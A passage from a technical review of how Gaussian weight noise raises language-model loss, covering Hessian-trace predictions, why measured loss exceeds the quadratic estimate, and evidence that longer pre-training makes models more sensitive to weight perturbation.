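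One can estimate the trace with less computation by running the noise test at a very small σ, multiplying the average rise in loss by 2 and dividing by σ². An estimate made this way can't serve as an independent check of the formula. Rounding can also distort it. With a trace of 2,000 and σ = 0.0001, the rise is 0.00001 nats, while neighboring 32-bit numbers near a loss of 3 are 0.00000024 apart.

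### Two sources of curvature

The loss can curve along a direction in weight space for two reasons. The loss is a curved function of the logits, the model's raw scores, and the logits are themselves curved functions of the weights. Applying the chain rule twice separates the two:

H = JᵀH_zJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, J contains the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, H_z contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and ∇²zₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of zₖ with respect to the weights.

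The first part, JᵀH_zJ, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is what the Hessian would be if the logits were linear in the weights. For cross-entropy loss, it has no negative eigenvalues, so its contribution to the predicted rise can't be negative.

*Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) calls the second part the nonlinear modeling error. Only this part contains the curvature of the network's outputs. It multiplies each logit's curvature by that logit's prediction error, which is the model's probability for the token minus the correct value of 1 or 0. The result can be positive or negative.

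Dropping the second part can double the predicted rise in loss. For example, a model with one weight w, output w² and target 2 has the loss (w² − 2)². At w = 1, the Gauss-Newton part is 8 and the nonlinear modeling error is −4, so the true second derivative is 4. At σ = 0.1, the Gauss-Newton part alone predicts an average rise of 0.04, while the full Hessian predicts 0.02, close to the exact value of 0.0203.

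Many researchers drop the second part because it vanishes when a model fits its data perfectly, but language models don't fit their data that well. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) points out that a pre-training corpus is too large for the model to fit every token exactly. The same beginning can also have many continuations, and no model can give each of them a probability of 1.

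The second part can still average to zero. Suppose the target in the one-weight example is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. At w = 1, the nonlinear modeling error is 4 for one target and −4 for the other, so the average Hessian is 8, which is exactly the Gauss-Newton part, even though the model's output never matches the target. Dauphin and colleagues show that the term also averages to zero if the labels are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities.

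A language model whose probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token would therefore have no nonlinear modeling error on average. Liu and colleagues call this condition the saturation regime. They came close to it with artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, but they consider it computationally challenging to reach with large-scale real data. For real models, the Gauss-Newton trace may be a good substitute for the Hessian trace, but its accuracy needs checking, particularly for early checkpoints or text unlike the training data.

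The standard analysis of training with weight noise treats the noise as a penalty on the Gauss-Newton part alone, but the noise also penalizes the nonlinear modeling error. Dauphin and colleagues report that this second penalty strongly affects how well image classifiers generalize. Their evidence concerns noise during training, but the same algebra applies to a noise test on a finished model.

They also identify a problem with calculating the trace in standard software. A rectifier has a kink at zero and is straight everywhere else, so automatic differentiation assigns it a second derivative of zero. In a plain rectifier network, the calculated diagonal of the nonlinear modeling error is therefore zero. Noise of any finite size can still push a unit across its kink and change the loss in a way that the calculated trace omits. Smooth activation functions, such as GELU or the SwiGLU in the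 models that Springer and colleagues trained, don't have this problem.

### Comparisons with measured losses

Springer and colleagues ran the most direct check on language models. They took three models with 30 million non-embedding weights, trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and moved each along one random draw of layer-scaled noise. The measured loss followed the curve calculated from the Hessian only close to the trained weights. Because they used a single direction, the test compares the loss with εᵀHε for that draw, and supports the trace formula only to the extent that the draw is typical.

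An earlier comparison averaged over many draws but used image classifiers. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, fine-tuned two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. For each noise scale they averaged the rise in loss over 500 draws of isotropic noise, and compared it with an estimate from the Hessian traces of the layers. Four of their eleven noise scales show the pattern:

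| σ (weights' own units) | ResNet-18, measured rise | ResNet-18, Hessian estimate | ResNet-50, measured rise | ResNet-50, Hessian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 1.24 |
| 0.013 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.016 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 3.80 | 3.18 |
| 0.020 | 4.43 | 4.27 | 5.03 | 4.97 |

Ju and colleagues call the estimate remarkably accurate and report a relative error within 3%, but their measure squares the errors. The 0.75% they report for ResNet-18 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 9%. For ResNet-50 at σ = 0.010, the estimate is more than three times the measured rise in loss.

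The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, for two further reasons. The formula that Ju and colleagues print lacks the factor ½. If they calculated the estimates as printed, the correct quadratic predictions are half as large, and the measured rise for ResNet-18 exceeds them by at least 60% at every noise scale. The noise was also severe. Assigning equal probability to all 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6 nats, so a rise of more than 4 nats means that the classifier has lost nearly everything it learned. At that point the loss levels off while the quadratic estimate keeps rising, so the two must be close at some noise scale.

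A test on a much larger language model comes from research on quantization. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, describe the damage to a layer by its relative error t, where t² is the average squared change in the layer's weights divided by their total square. Under their theorem, small errors in different layers add up:

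expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + …

Each α is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantization method. The relationship is linear in t², hence the name.

For Gaussian noise, this is the unequal-noise formula with the noise measured relative to the layer's weights. A relative error of t means noise with a standard deviation of t times the layer's root-mean-square weight. The constant α is then half the layer's mean squared weight times its Hessian trace, where the Hessian is of perplexity rather than loss. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian of perplexity equals the original perplexity times the Hessian of the loss.

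Rounding errors aren't independent Gaussian numbers, so the theorem also requires the Hessian to be roughly diagonal, with equal diagonal entries within a layer, once each layer is scaled by the size of its weights. Malinovskii and colleagues examined small groups of weights in OPT-125M and found that the diagonal stood out clearly. But a large eigenvalue could be nearly invisible in such a small sample. An outlier eigenvalue of 50, spread evenly over the 589,824 weights of a single matrix, adds less than 0.0001 to each entry. The theorem can work even if the assumption fails, provided that the rounding errors point in sufficiently random directions, because the average increase in loss then depends only on the trace.

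To find the constants, the researchers added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, at 15 noise levels, and fitted α to the change in perplexity. They then quantized every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, and compared the resulting perplexity with the sum. The measured perplexity was close to the sum above 3 bits per weight and diverged from it below. At 3 bits, the lowest achievable error for Gaussian weights is about 13% to 19% of a layer's typical weight size, depending on how many weights the method rounds together, so the quadratic rule held for errors up to roughly that size.

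At the lower end of that range, one version with 3.25 bits per weight had a perplexity of 7.11, compared with 5.61 for the original, which is a 0.24 nat increase in loss. Using the fitted constants to give sensitive layers more bits, at the same average of 3.25, reduced perplexity to 6.36. The constants therefore help identify which layers are fragile.

The experiment confirms that damage grows with the square of the error, that it adds up across layers, and that Gaussian noise can stand in for rounding error. It doesn't test whether the Hessian trace gives the right constants, because Malinovskii and colleagues obtained them from noise tests. If perplexity rises exactly quadratically with the error, the loss in nats rises slightly more slowly. When perplexity rises from 5.61 to 7.11, the loss rises by 0.24 nats, while a quadratic extrapolation from very small noise would give 0.27.

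*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) restates the theorem as a leading-order result for small perturbations. It cautions that many quantization methods minimize the error in a layer's output on sample text, not the error in its weights. The two agree only if the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't guarantee that reducing every layer's output error will improve the model's perplexity.

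## Why the loss rises faster than the quadratic prediction

The quadratic prediction uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. Noise moves the model away from those weights, and if the curvature around them is greater on average, the loss rises more than predicted. In language models, the curvature can increase away from the trained weights because layers multiply one another's errors and because the loss is nearly flat where a prediction is confident. Neither cause has this effect in every case, and at extreme noise scales the quadratic prediction can become too high.

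### The gap in small language models

Springer and colleagues give the clearest report of the gap. In their comparison on three small models under weight noise, the quadratic approximation held only near the trained weights. The models belong to OLMo, an open family of language models. Springer and colleagues call them "OLMo-30B" in the text of the experiment, but they have 30 million parameters outside the embeddings, not 30 billion. They have six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

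The researchers plotted the results first for noise scales extremely close to zero and then over a wider range, where the measured loss was "substantially higher" than the parabola calculated from the Hessian.

Springer and colleagues also found this gap in a direction that was not random. They fine-tuned each model on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and moved the weights along the straight line from the pre-trained model to the fine-tuned one. The pre-training loss again followed the parabola near the start and rose well above it farther along.

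Training tends to increase the curvature at the trained weights, which is called progressive sharpening. Springer and colleagues conclude that this increase can't fully explain the damage from large weight changes, because the loss also rises by more than the curvature predicts.

The evidence is thin because the text gives no ratio of measured to predicted loss, and the comparison covers only one noise draw and one fine-tuning dataset for each of three models of the same size. Tests on larger models and other training recipes would probably add more evidence than extra noise draws.

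### An exact formula for the excess

The excess over the quadratic prediction has an exact expression in terms of the Hessian trace at other points. Write s for the noise variance σ², z for a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and F(s) for the average loss at that variance:

F(s) = E[L(θ + √s · z)]

Three steps give the rate at which F grows:

1. Differentiating with respect to s gives dF/ds = 1/(2√s) · Σᵢ E[zᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ], with the slopes taken at the noisy weights.
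2. For a standard Gaussian zᵢ and a smooth function f, integration by parts gives E[zᵢ f(z)] = E[∂f/∂zᵢ]. Here f is the slope, and its derivative with respect to zᵢ is √s · Hᵢᵢ.
3. The factors of √s cancel, which leaves dF/ds = ½ · E[tr H(θ + √s · z)].

Let T(s) be the average trace in the last step, so that T(0) is the trace at the trained weights. Adding up the growth from zero to σ² gives the whole rise in loss:

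average rise = ½ ∫₀^σ² T(s) ds

The quadratic prediction is the same integral with T(s) held at T(0). Subtracting it leaves

excess = ½ ∫₀^σ² [T(s) − T(0)] ds

T(s) is the expected trace of the Hessian when Gaussian noise of variance s is added to the trained weights. At noise variance σ², the expected loss rises by half the integral of T(s) from 0 to σ², while the quadratic approximation predicts a rise of σ²T(0)/2. The prediction is therefore too low if the average of T(s) over that range exceeds T(0). For example, the loss w⁴ has second derivative 12w², so at w = 0, T(s) = 12s and T(0) = 0. The quadratic approximation predicts no rise, but the expected loss rises by 3σ⁴. With layer-scaled noise, the same formula holds if each weight is measured in units of its layer's initial standard deviation.

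Step 3 is a form of the heat equation, with noise variance in place of time. *Analytic expressions for the output evolution of a deep neural network* (Borovykh, 2019) uses a more general equation of this type to study noise during training, when the gradient also moves the weights in a particular direction. Without the gradient term, and with noise of constant strength, that equation reduces to the one in step 3.

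Expanding F(s) in powers of s gives the corrections to the quadratic prediction:

average rise = σ²/2 · ΔL + σ⁴/8 · Δ²L + σ⁶/48 · Δ³L + …

The Laplacian Δ sums the second derivatives with respect to each weight, so ΔL is the Hessian trace. Applying Δ again gives Δ²L, which measures how the trace curves around the trained weights. If Δ²L is positive, the measured loss initially rises above the quadratic prediction.

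Adding more terms may not extend the approximation's range indefinitely. Borovykh notes that a related expansion is guaranteed to converge only for short times, and that it needs more terms farther from the starting point. In a noise test, a short time corresponds to a small noise variance.

One draw also has an exact formula, which covers both the random and the fine-tuning direction. If the weights move a fraction t of the way along a fixed step ε, the excess over the second-order approximation after the full step is

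∫₀¹ (1 − t) · [εᵀH(θ + tε)ε − εᵀH(θ)ε] dt

The factor 1 − t gives more weight to curvature near the start, because an early increase in slope affects the rest of the step. In the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the weighted average of the curvature along the line must therefore have been higher than the curvature at the start.

### Reading the curvature from a loss curve

The average Hessian trace at a given noise variance is twice the slope of the loss plotted against σ² at that variance. An experimenter can therefore use a noise test to measure how curvature changes without computing the Hessian.

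The table shows an example, using the losses that Chen and colleagues published for the small GPT-2-style model they trained. The prediction assumes a trace of 1,600, the value that fits the smallest noise scales. The last column is twice the rise in loss since the previous row, divided by the increase in noise variance.

| Noise scale σ (weights' own units) | Measured rise (nats) | Quadratic prediction (nats) | Average trace since the previous row |
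|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,600 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1,600 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 2,600 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 4,500 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 8,400 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 | 10,600 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 0.98 | 8,200 |

The average trace grows more than sixfold and then starts to fall. At σ = 0.035, the measured rise in loss is 4.4 times the quadratic prediction, and the gap is still widening because the trace remains well above 1,600.

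These figures are rough. The published losses have two decimal places, so rounding alone allows a trace from 800 to 2,400 in the first row. The calculation also assumes that the losses are close to the average over many draws. The growth in the later rows is too large to be due to rounding.

### Layers multiply one another's errors

A network with two layers of weights is enough to produce an excess. Springer and colleagues analyze a linear network that multiplies its input by W₂ and then by W₁, where both are d × d matrices. Its loss is the squared distance between the product W₁W₂ and a target matrix A:

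L = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Adding noise matrices α and β to the two layers changes the product to

(W₁ + α)(W₂ + β) = W₁W₂ + αW₂ + W₁β + αβ

Since α and β are independent with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero when the distance is squared. The average rise in loss is

dσ²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + d³σ⁴

The first term is the quadratic prediction. The second comes from αβ, the noise in one layer multiplied by the noise in the other.

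In this theory, training learns the target one feature at a time, where each feature is a singular value of A, the strength of the matrix along one direction. Suppose d = 100 and the network has learned ten features of strength 1. Then ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² are both 10, and the quadratic prediction is 2,000σ². At σ = 0.01, the prediction is 0.2 and the excess is 0.01. At σ = 0.05, the prediction is 5 and the excess is 6.25, so the loss rises by 11.25, more than twice the prediction.

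The extra curvature in the integral formula arises because noise makes both layers' weights larger on average. The curvature with respect to one layer's weights grows with the size of the other layer's weights, because the other layer amplifies any error. At σ = 0.05, noise raises the average of both ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² from 10 to 35, so the average Hessian trace rises in proportion, from 4,000 to 14,000.

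The excess d³σ⁴ depends on the network's width and the noise scale, but not on what the network has learned. Increasing the number of features of strength 1 from ten to twenty doubles the quadratic prediction at σ = 0.05 to 10, but the excess remains 6.25. The excess cancels when Springer and colleagues compare the noisy losses of successive checkpoints, so they don't need to calculate it.

The two-layer theory can therefore explain why the loss exceeds the quadratic prediction, but not why the excess might differ between checkpoints. It explains progressive sensitivity, the growth of sensitivity during pre-training, using only the quadratic term, but the Hessian experiment found that the quadratic approximation doesn't explain the damage at large noise scales.

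### More layers, residual connections and normalization

The excess grows quickly with depth. Consider a chain of 32 weights multiplied together, with relative noise of size r on each weight. Every factor multiplies the average square of the output by 1 + r², so the whole chain multiplies it by

(1 + r²)³²

The quadratic approximation keeps only 1 + 32r². With 10% noise, the average square grows by a factor of 1.37, close to the predicted 1.32. With 30% noise, it grows by a factor of about 15.8, compared with a predicted 3.9. If the loss is the squared difference from an original output of 1, it rises by 14.8 on average, compared with a predicted 2.9. Including the σ⁴ correction raises the prediction only to 6.9, and higher-order terms account for the rest.

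In a chain of single numbers, most draws of 30% noise shrink the output, and a few very large products raise the average. A wide network is more predictable than this because each output depends on many independent noise values. If every layer is a wide matrix that would preserve the length of its input without noise, the noise increases the squared length by close to 9% per layer in almost every draw.

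Transformers differ from this chain in two important ways. First, they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. A residual layer with a single weight w multiplies its input by 1 + w. If w = 0.1 in all 32 layers, noise of 30% on w changes each factor by less than 3%. The average square of the output then grows by 2.41%, close to the quadratic prediction of 2.38%.

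Residual connections therefore extend the range in which the quadratic approximation works, but only while the noise in each layer is small compared with the signal that bypasses it. If the noise on w has a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the size of w, the average square grows by a factor of 9.9, whereas the quadratic approximation gives 3.4.

Second, transformers have normalization layers, and these can turn an excess into a shortfall. Take the wide chain of 32 layers with 30% noise, and rescale its final vector to length 1. Before rescaling, the squared length is about 15.8 times the original, and nearly all of the addition is perpendicular to the original vector. The cosine of the angle between the clean and the noisy vector is about 1/√15.8, or 0.25. The squared distance between the rescaled vectors is therefore

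2 · (1 − 0.25) = 1.5

The quadratic prediction for this squared distance is 32r², or 2.9, which is now too high. Two perpendicular unit vectors have a squared distance of 2, and more noise can't raise the average much above that.

Some products of noisy weights remain despite normalization. An attention layer, for example, multiplies queries by keys, and both come from noisy matrices. But errors don't grow without limit as they pass through a transformer. The excess in the models of Springer and colleagues probably also depends on how the loss responds to changes in the logits.

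### Confident predictions look flat

Cross-entropy loss has little curvature when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the correct one leads by m logits. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

and its second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. At m = 5, p is 0.9933, the loss is 0.0067 nats and the second derivative is 0.0066. At a tie the second derivative is 0.25, almost 40 times as large.

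Noise that reduces the lead can move the model from the flat region of the loss curve, through the curved region, and onto the slope beyond, where each further one-logit drop adds about 1 nat to the loss. The curvature at m = 5 gives almost no information about that slope. The next table compares the quadratic prediction with the true average rise, calculated for Gaussian noise on a lead of 5 logits.

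| Standard deviation of the noise on the lead (logits) | Quadratic prediction (nats) | Average rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 33 | 37 |
| 200 | 133 | 77 |

With a standard deviation of 5, the loss rises about six times as much as the quadratic approximation predicts. About 16% of draws reverse the lead, and these draws cause most of the rise.

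Adding higher-order terms doesn't fix the prediction here. The σ⁴ term raises it from 0.08 to 0.58 nats, above the true value of 0.49, and the σ⁶ term raises it to 2.3. Extending the series can make it less accurate, the kind of failure Borovykh warns of for long times.

A large vocabulary makes the loss exceed the quadratic prediction by more. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9933 and the rest is spread evenly over 50,303 other tokens. If each of those other tokens receives independent logit noise with a standard deviation of 3, the noise multiplies its unnormalized probability by a random factor that averages e^(9/2), or about 90. The loss then rises by about 0.46 nats, compared with a quadratic prediction of 0.03.

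A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix and the model's final vector h, so noise of scale σ in the matrix's weights adds independent noise of standard deviation σ‖h‖ to every logit. The formula for logit noise in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* then applies, with σ‖h‖ as the noise scale. In the 30-million-parameter models, h has 384 entries. If a typical entry has size 1, then ‖h‖ is about 20, and logit noise with a standard deviation of 3 requires weight noise of about 0.15, in the same units as the weights.

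When the model is torn between two equally likely tokens, however, noise with a standard deviation of 5 on the lead raises the loss by 1.4 nats, less than the quadratic prediction of 3.1. If every prediction in a text were either a tie or a lead of 5, more than four-fifths would have to be leads of 5 for this noise to raise the total loss by more than the quadratic prediction. When the probability is spread evenly over 50,304 tokens, independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each logit raises the loss by close to the predicted 4.5 nats.

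The text and the model therefore determine whether flat, confident predictions explain the excess. Small models make uncertain predictions for many tokens, but their predictions can still be nearly certain for others, such as the end of a long word. One could test the explanation by grouping tokens by the model's confidence before the noise and comparing each group's rise in loss with its own quadratic prediction. If the explanation is right, most of the excess should come from the high-confidence groups.

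### Which part of the Hessian changes

The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian treats the logits as linear in the weights, which helps separate the two causes. If the network were linear in its weights, its layers couldn't multiply one another's errors, and only the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits could change. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, that curvature would be constant, so any excess over the quadratic prediction would have to come from the network.

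The units inside a network can also have flat regions next to curved ones. Dauphin and colleagues study a family of smooth activation functions that approach the rectifier as a parameter β increases. The second derivative is large only for inputs within about 1/β of zero. As β grows, this region narrows and the second derivative within it increases, while the area under the second derivative stays the same.

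Noise can push a unit's input across the bend in its activation function, as it can across a rectifier's kink, even when the Hessian at the trained weights shows almost no curvature. For a plain rectifier with an input of 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average output by 0.083, while the second derivative predicts no change. This increase can raise or lower the loss, depending on whether a larger output helps the prediction. The effect matters less for units that bend gradually, such as SwiGLU.

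### Negative curvature and the edge of stability

The quadratic approximation also fails when researchers use it to simulate training. Under the approximation, each step of full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ. Here λ is the eigenvalue and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights swing back and forth across the minimum with growing amplitude.

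Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the largest eigenvalue hovers just above this limit during full-batch training. The loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over longer ones, whereas a quadratic loss with the same curvature would diverge.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same happens in large language models. These models train on small random batches with adaptive optimizers, which choose a different step size for each weight, so the limit of 2/η doesn't carry over directly. The researchers instead compare real training from a checkpoint with simulated training on a quadratic approximation of the loss at that checkpoint.

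One of the two kinds of failure that Cai and colleagues report occurs at the edge of stability, where a small increase in the learning rate makes the simulated training diverge but barely changes the real training. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. This failure was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example after the usual reduction toward the end of training, or when the batches were too small.

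They observed the other failure, which they call the edge of convexity, in every language model they trained. It occurs because the Hessian always has some negative eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ, each step of the simulation multiplies the distance by 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 for any learning rate η. With η|λ| = 0.01, the distance grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Real training remains stable because the actual loss doesn't keep curving downward.

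The ICLR 2026 abstract by Cai and colleagues refers to models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, while the full text covers models with up to 787 million. Either way, the paper tests the quadratic approximation on much larger models than the test on 30-million-parameter models did. However, it concerns many training steps and doesn't measure the loss after random weight noise.

The edge of stability is unlikely to explain why the loss in a noise test rises faster than the quadratic approximation predicts. At the edge of stability, the approximation overestimates the damage, because the simulated weights diverge along sharp directions while the real weights don't. Springer and colleagues also reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of training, and Cai and colleagues found that this error disappears at sufficiently low learning rates.

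Negative curvature can contribute to the loss rising faster than the quadratic prediction. Negative eigenvalues lower the Hessian trace and therefore the prediction, but cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so the loss must stop curving downward somewhere. For example, the loss w⁴ − w² + 1 has a second derivative of −2 at w = 0. At σ = 1, the quadratic approximation predicts that noise will lower the loss by 1 on average, but the noise raises it by 2.

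How much this adds in a language model is unknown. Cai and colleagues find that the most negative eigenvalue is smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one. The total effect on the trace also depends on the number of negative eigenvalues and on how far the noise must move the weights before the downward curvature ends.

### Where the prediction becomes too high

A language model's loss eventually grows more slowly than the quadratic prediction, which rises without limit. A noisy model's loss can exceed the 10.8 nats it would get by assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens, but the size of its logits limits how far. If every logit lies between −10 and 10, for example, the loss at any position is at most about 31 nats.

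Most current language models normalize the final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Noise in earlier layers can change that vector's direction but can't lengthen it beyond a fixed limit, so it can't raise the loss above a fixed maximum. Noise in the unembedding matrix enlarges the logits and raises that maximum, but for large σ the maximum grows only in proportion to σ, provided that the gains of the final normalization layer receive no noise. If the Hessian trace is positive, the quadratic prediction grows in proportion to σ² and must eventually exceed the measured rise.

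In the two-token example, the quadratic prediction also ends up above the true average loss, even though the logits have no limit. The loss grows at most linearly as the lead reverses, so the quadratic prediction overtakes the true average when the noise on the lead reaches a standard deviation of about 113 logits. The image classifiers of Ju and colleagues reached the leveling-off stage in practice.

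The quadratic approximation visibly underestimates the loss of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2-style model from σ = 0.015 through 0.035, the largest published noise scale. The loss starts at 3.05 nats, so a rise of about 7.8 nats would bring it to that of uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The parabola reaches that rise at σ ≈ 0.1. If the loss leveled off at the uniform-guessing value, the quadratic prediction would be too low for noise scales between roughly 0.01 and 0.1 and too high beyond. Near 0.1 the model would no longer predict text, so the quadratic prediction would be too low at nearly all the noise scales where a damaged model can still predict text to some extent.

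## Whether longer pre-training makes models more sensitive

Springer and colleagues found progressive sensitivity in small models, which seems to conflict with the widening basins that Chen and colleagues report. Much of the conflict is probably because the two groups measured different things. The learning-rate schedule also complicates the comparison, because it can change a model's sensitivity even when the number of training tokens stays the same.

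### Noise after 4 to 128 billion tokens

Springer and colleagues pre-trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of C4, with a separate run for each token budget. In each run, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 10% of training and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. They added noise of the same size to every finished model, scaling it in each layer by that layer's initial weights, and measured perplexity on held-out C4 text.

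At a fixed noise scale, the increase in perplexity caused by noise grew steadily with the token budget. Larger noise caused a larger increase, which also grew faster with the token budget. Perplexity without noise kept falling over the same range of budgets.

The perplexity of the noisy model is its clean perplexity plus the damage from noise. Suppose that doubling the pre-training budget lowers the clean perplexity from 26 to 25 but increases the damage from 3 points to 5. The noisy model's perplexity then rises from 29 to 30. In the experiment, the noisy model's perplexity first fell as the budget grew, because the clean perplexity dropped faster than the damage increased. It later rose, because the damage increased faster. With larger noise, it began rising at a smaller budget.

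Springer and colleagues call the turning point the inflection point, although mathematically it is a minimum. They call the stretch beyond it, where more pre-training makes the modified model worse, catastrophic overtraining. Progressive sensitivity doesn't require a U-shaped curve, because with small enough noise, sensitivity can grow throughout training while the noisy model keeps improving.

### Public checkpoints and the learning rate

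The researchers also added noise to checkpoints of three larger public models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber, which has 7 billion parameters. They plot perplexity after noise against training tokens for each, but give no numbers and draw no separate conclusion. The next table compares how heavily they trained their own models with how heavily these were trained, using ratios calculated from the models' nominal sizes.

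| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million parameters | 4 to 128 billion | 270 to 8,500 |
| 30 million parameters | 4 to 128 billion | 130 to 4,300 |
| 90 million parameters | 4 to 128 billion | 44 to 1,400 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 to 3.1 trillion | 40 to 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 to 3.9 trillion | 11 to 560 |
| LLM360-Amber | 0.12 to 1.3 trillion | 17 to 190 |

A common rule of thumb is that a fixed compute budget is best used by training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Even the shortest runs of the small models exceed this ratio, so the controlled experiment covers only training that is long by this standard. That range is relevant in practice because Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

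Springer and colleagues point out that public checkpoints all come from one training run, during which the learning rate falls, so a later checkpoint has seen more tokens and also has a lower learning rate. Either difference could make it more sensitive. Training a separate model for each token budget, with the learning rate reduced to zero every time, removes this confound.

It doesn't remove every effect of the schedule, because longer runs also have a longer phase in which the learning rate falls. In the small models, this phase lasted 3.6 billion tokens in the shortest run and 115 billion in the longest. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the length of this phase matters in its own right in models of 60 million parameters.

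They kept the budget at 192 billion tokens and held the learning rate constant until a final annealing phase, which lowered it to a tenth of its peak. Models with shorter annealing phases were less sensitive to Gaussian noise. Annealing for 20% of training gave the lowest loss without noise, but not the lowest sensitivity. In a separate comparison with a cosine schedule, higher peak learning rates also reduced sensitivity.

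These results show that sensitivity can change substantially at a fixed number of tokens. Part of the increase in sensitivity that Springer and colleagues attribute to extra tokens may therefore come from longer annealing. The results don't overturn their finding, because their runs followed a common recipe, and a developer who extends such a recipe would lengthen the annealing phase too. A cleaner test would vary the token budget while annealing every model over the same number of tokens.

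Watts and colleagues also applied isotropic noise to models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens. Models trained with AdamW did worse than models trained with methods that favor flat regions, and the gap was widest at the highest token budgets. Growing sensitivity in the AdamW models would produce this pattern. However, the two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

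### A network that learns features one at a time

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with the same two-layer linear network that shows how layers multiply one another's errors. Its features, the singular values of the d × d target matrix, have decreasing strengths:

σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d

Here σₙ is the strength of feature n, and γ is the noise scale. Saxe et al. and Gidel et al. had already shown that such a network, starting from very small weights, learns its features one after another, strongest first.

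Learning feature n has a benefit and a cost:

1. While the feature is missing, it contributes σₙ² to the loss. Learning it removes that amount.
2. The network stores the feature by giving it a strength of √σₙ in each layer, so that the product is σₙ.
3. Each layer passes on the noise in the other layer. The new feature amplifies this noise and adds dγ²σₙ to the average loss for each layer, or 2dγ²σₙ in total.

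The net change in the loss under noise is therefore

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

A feature lowers the noisy loss if its strength is above 2dγ² and raises it if its strength is below that. This is because the loss a feature removes is proportional to the square of its strength, while the loss it adds under noise is proportional to the strength itself.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 2 × 100 × 0.0025 = 0.5. The table shows the first five features of such a network, with illustrative strengths.

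| Feature strength σₙ | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added through noise | Net change in noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

The clean loss falls at every step, while the noisy loss starts rising after the third feature, giving the U-shape seen in the experiment. Raising γ to 0.07 moves the threshold to 0.98, and the noisy loss starts rising earlier, after the second feature, as it did in the experiment under larger noise. At γ = 0.025, the threshold is 0.125, and learning each of the five features lowers the noisy loss.

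The formal theorem covers fewer cases than this calculation. It guarantees a rise in the noisy loss only for features weaker than dγ², which is 0.25 in the example, because real training leaves the unlearned features slightly above zero and the proof must allow for that error. Catastrophic overtraining depends on the noise, although Springer and colleagues describe the result as showing that it is inevitable. If even the weakest feature is stronger than 2dγ², the noisy loss never starts to rise.

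The analysis assumes a much simpler setting than a language model. It uses a two-layer linear network with squared-error loss and Gaussian inputs, and training minimizes the loss on the whole input distribution instead of a finite sample. It also assumes that features don't interfere with one another. In a transformer, learning something new might change weights that already serve other purposes, which could make the added sensitivity larger or smaller.

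The mechanism may carry over. Text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. If a model learns the rare ones late, each lowers the loss only slightly but still depends on weights that noise can disturb. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because Springer and colleagues did not identify any features in their language models.

### Progressive sharpening and progressive sensitivity

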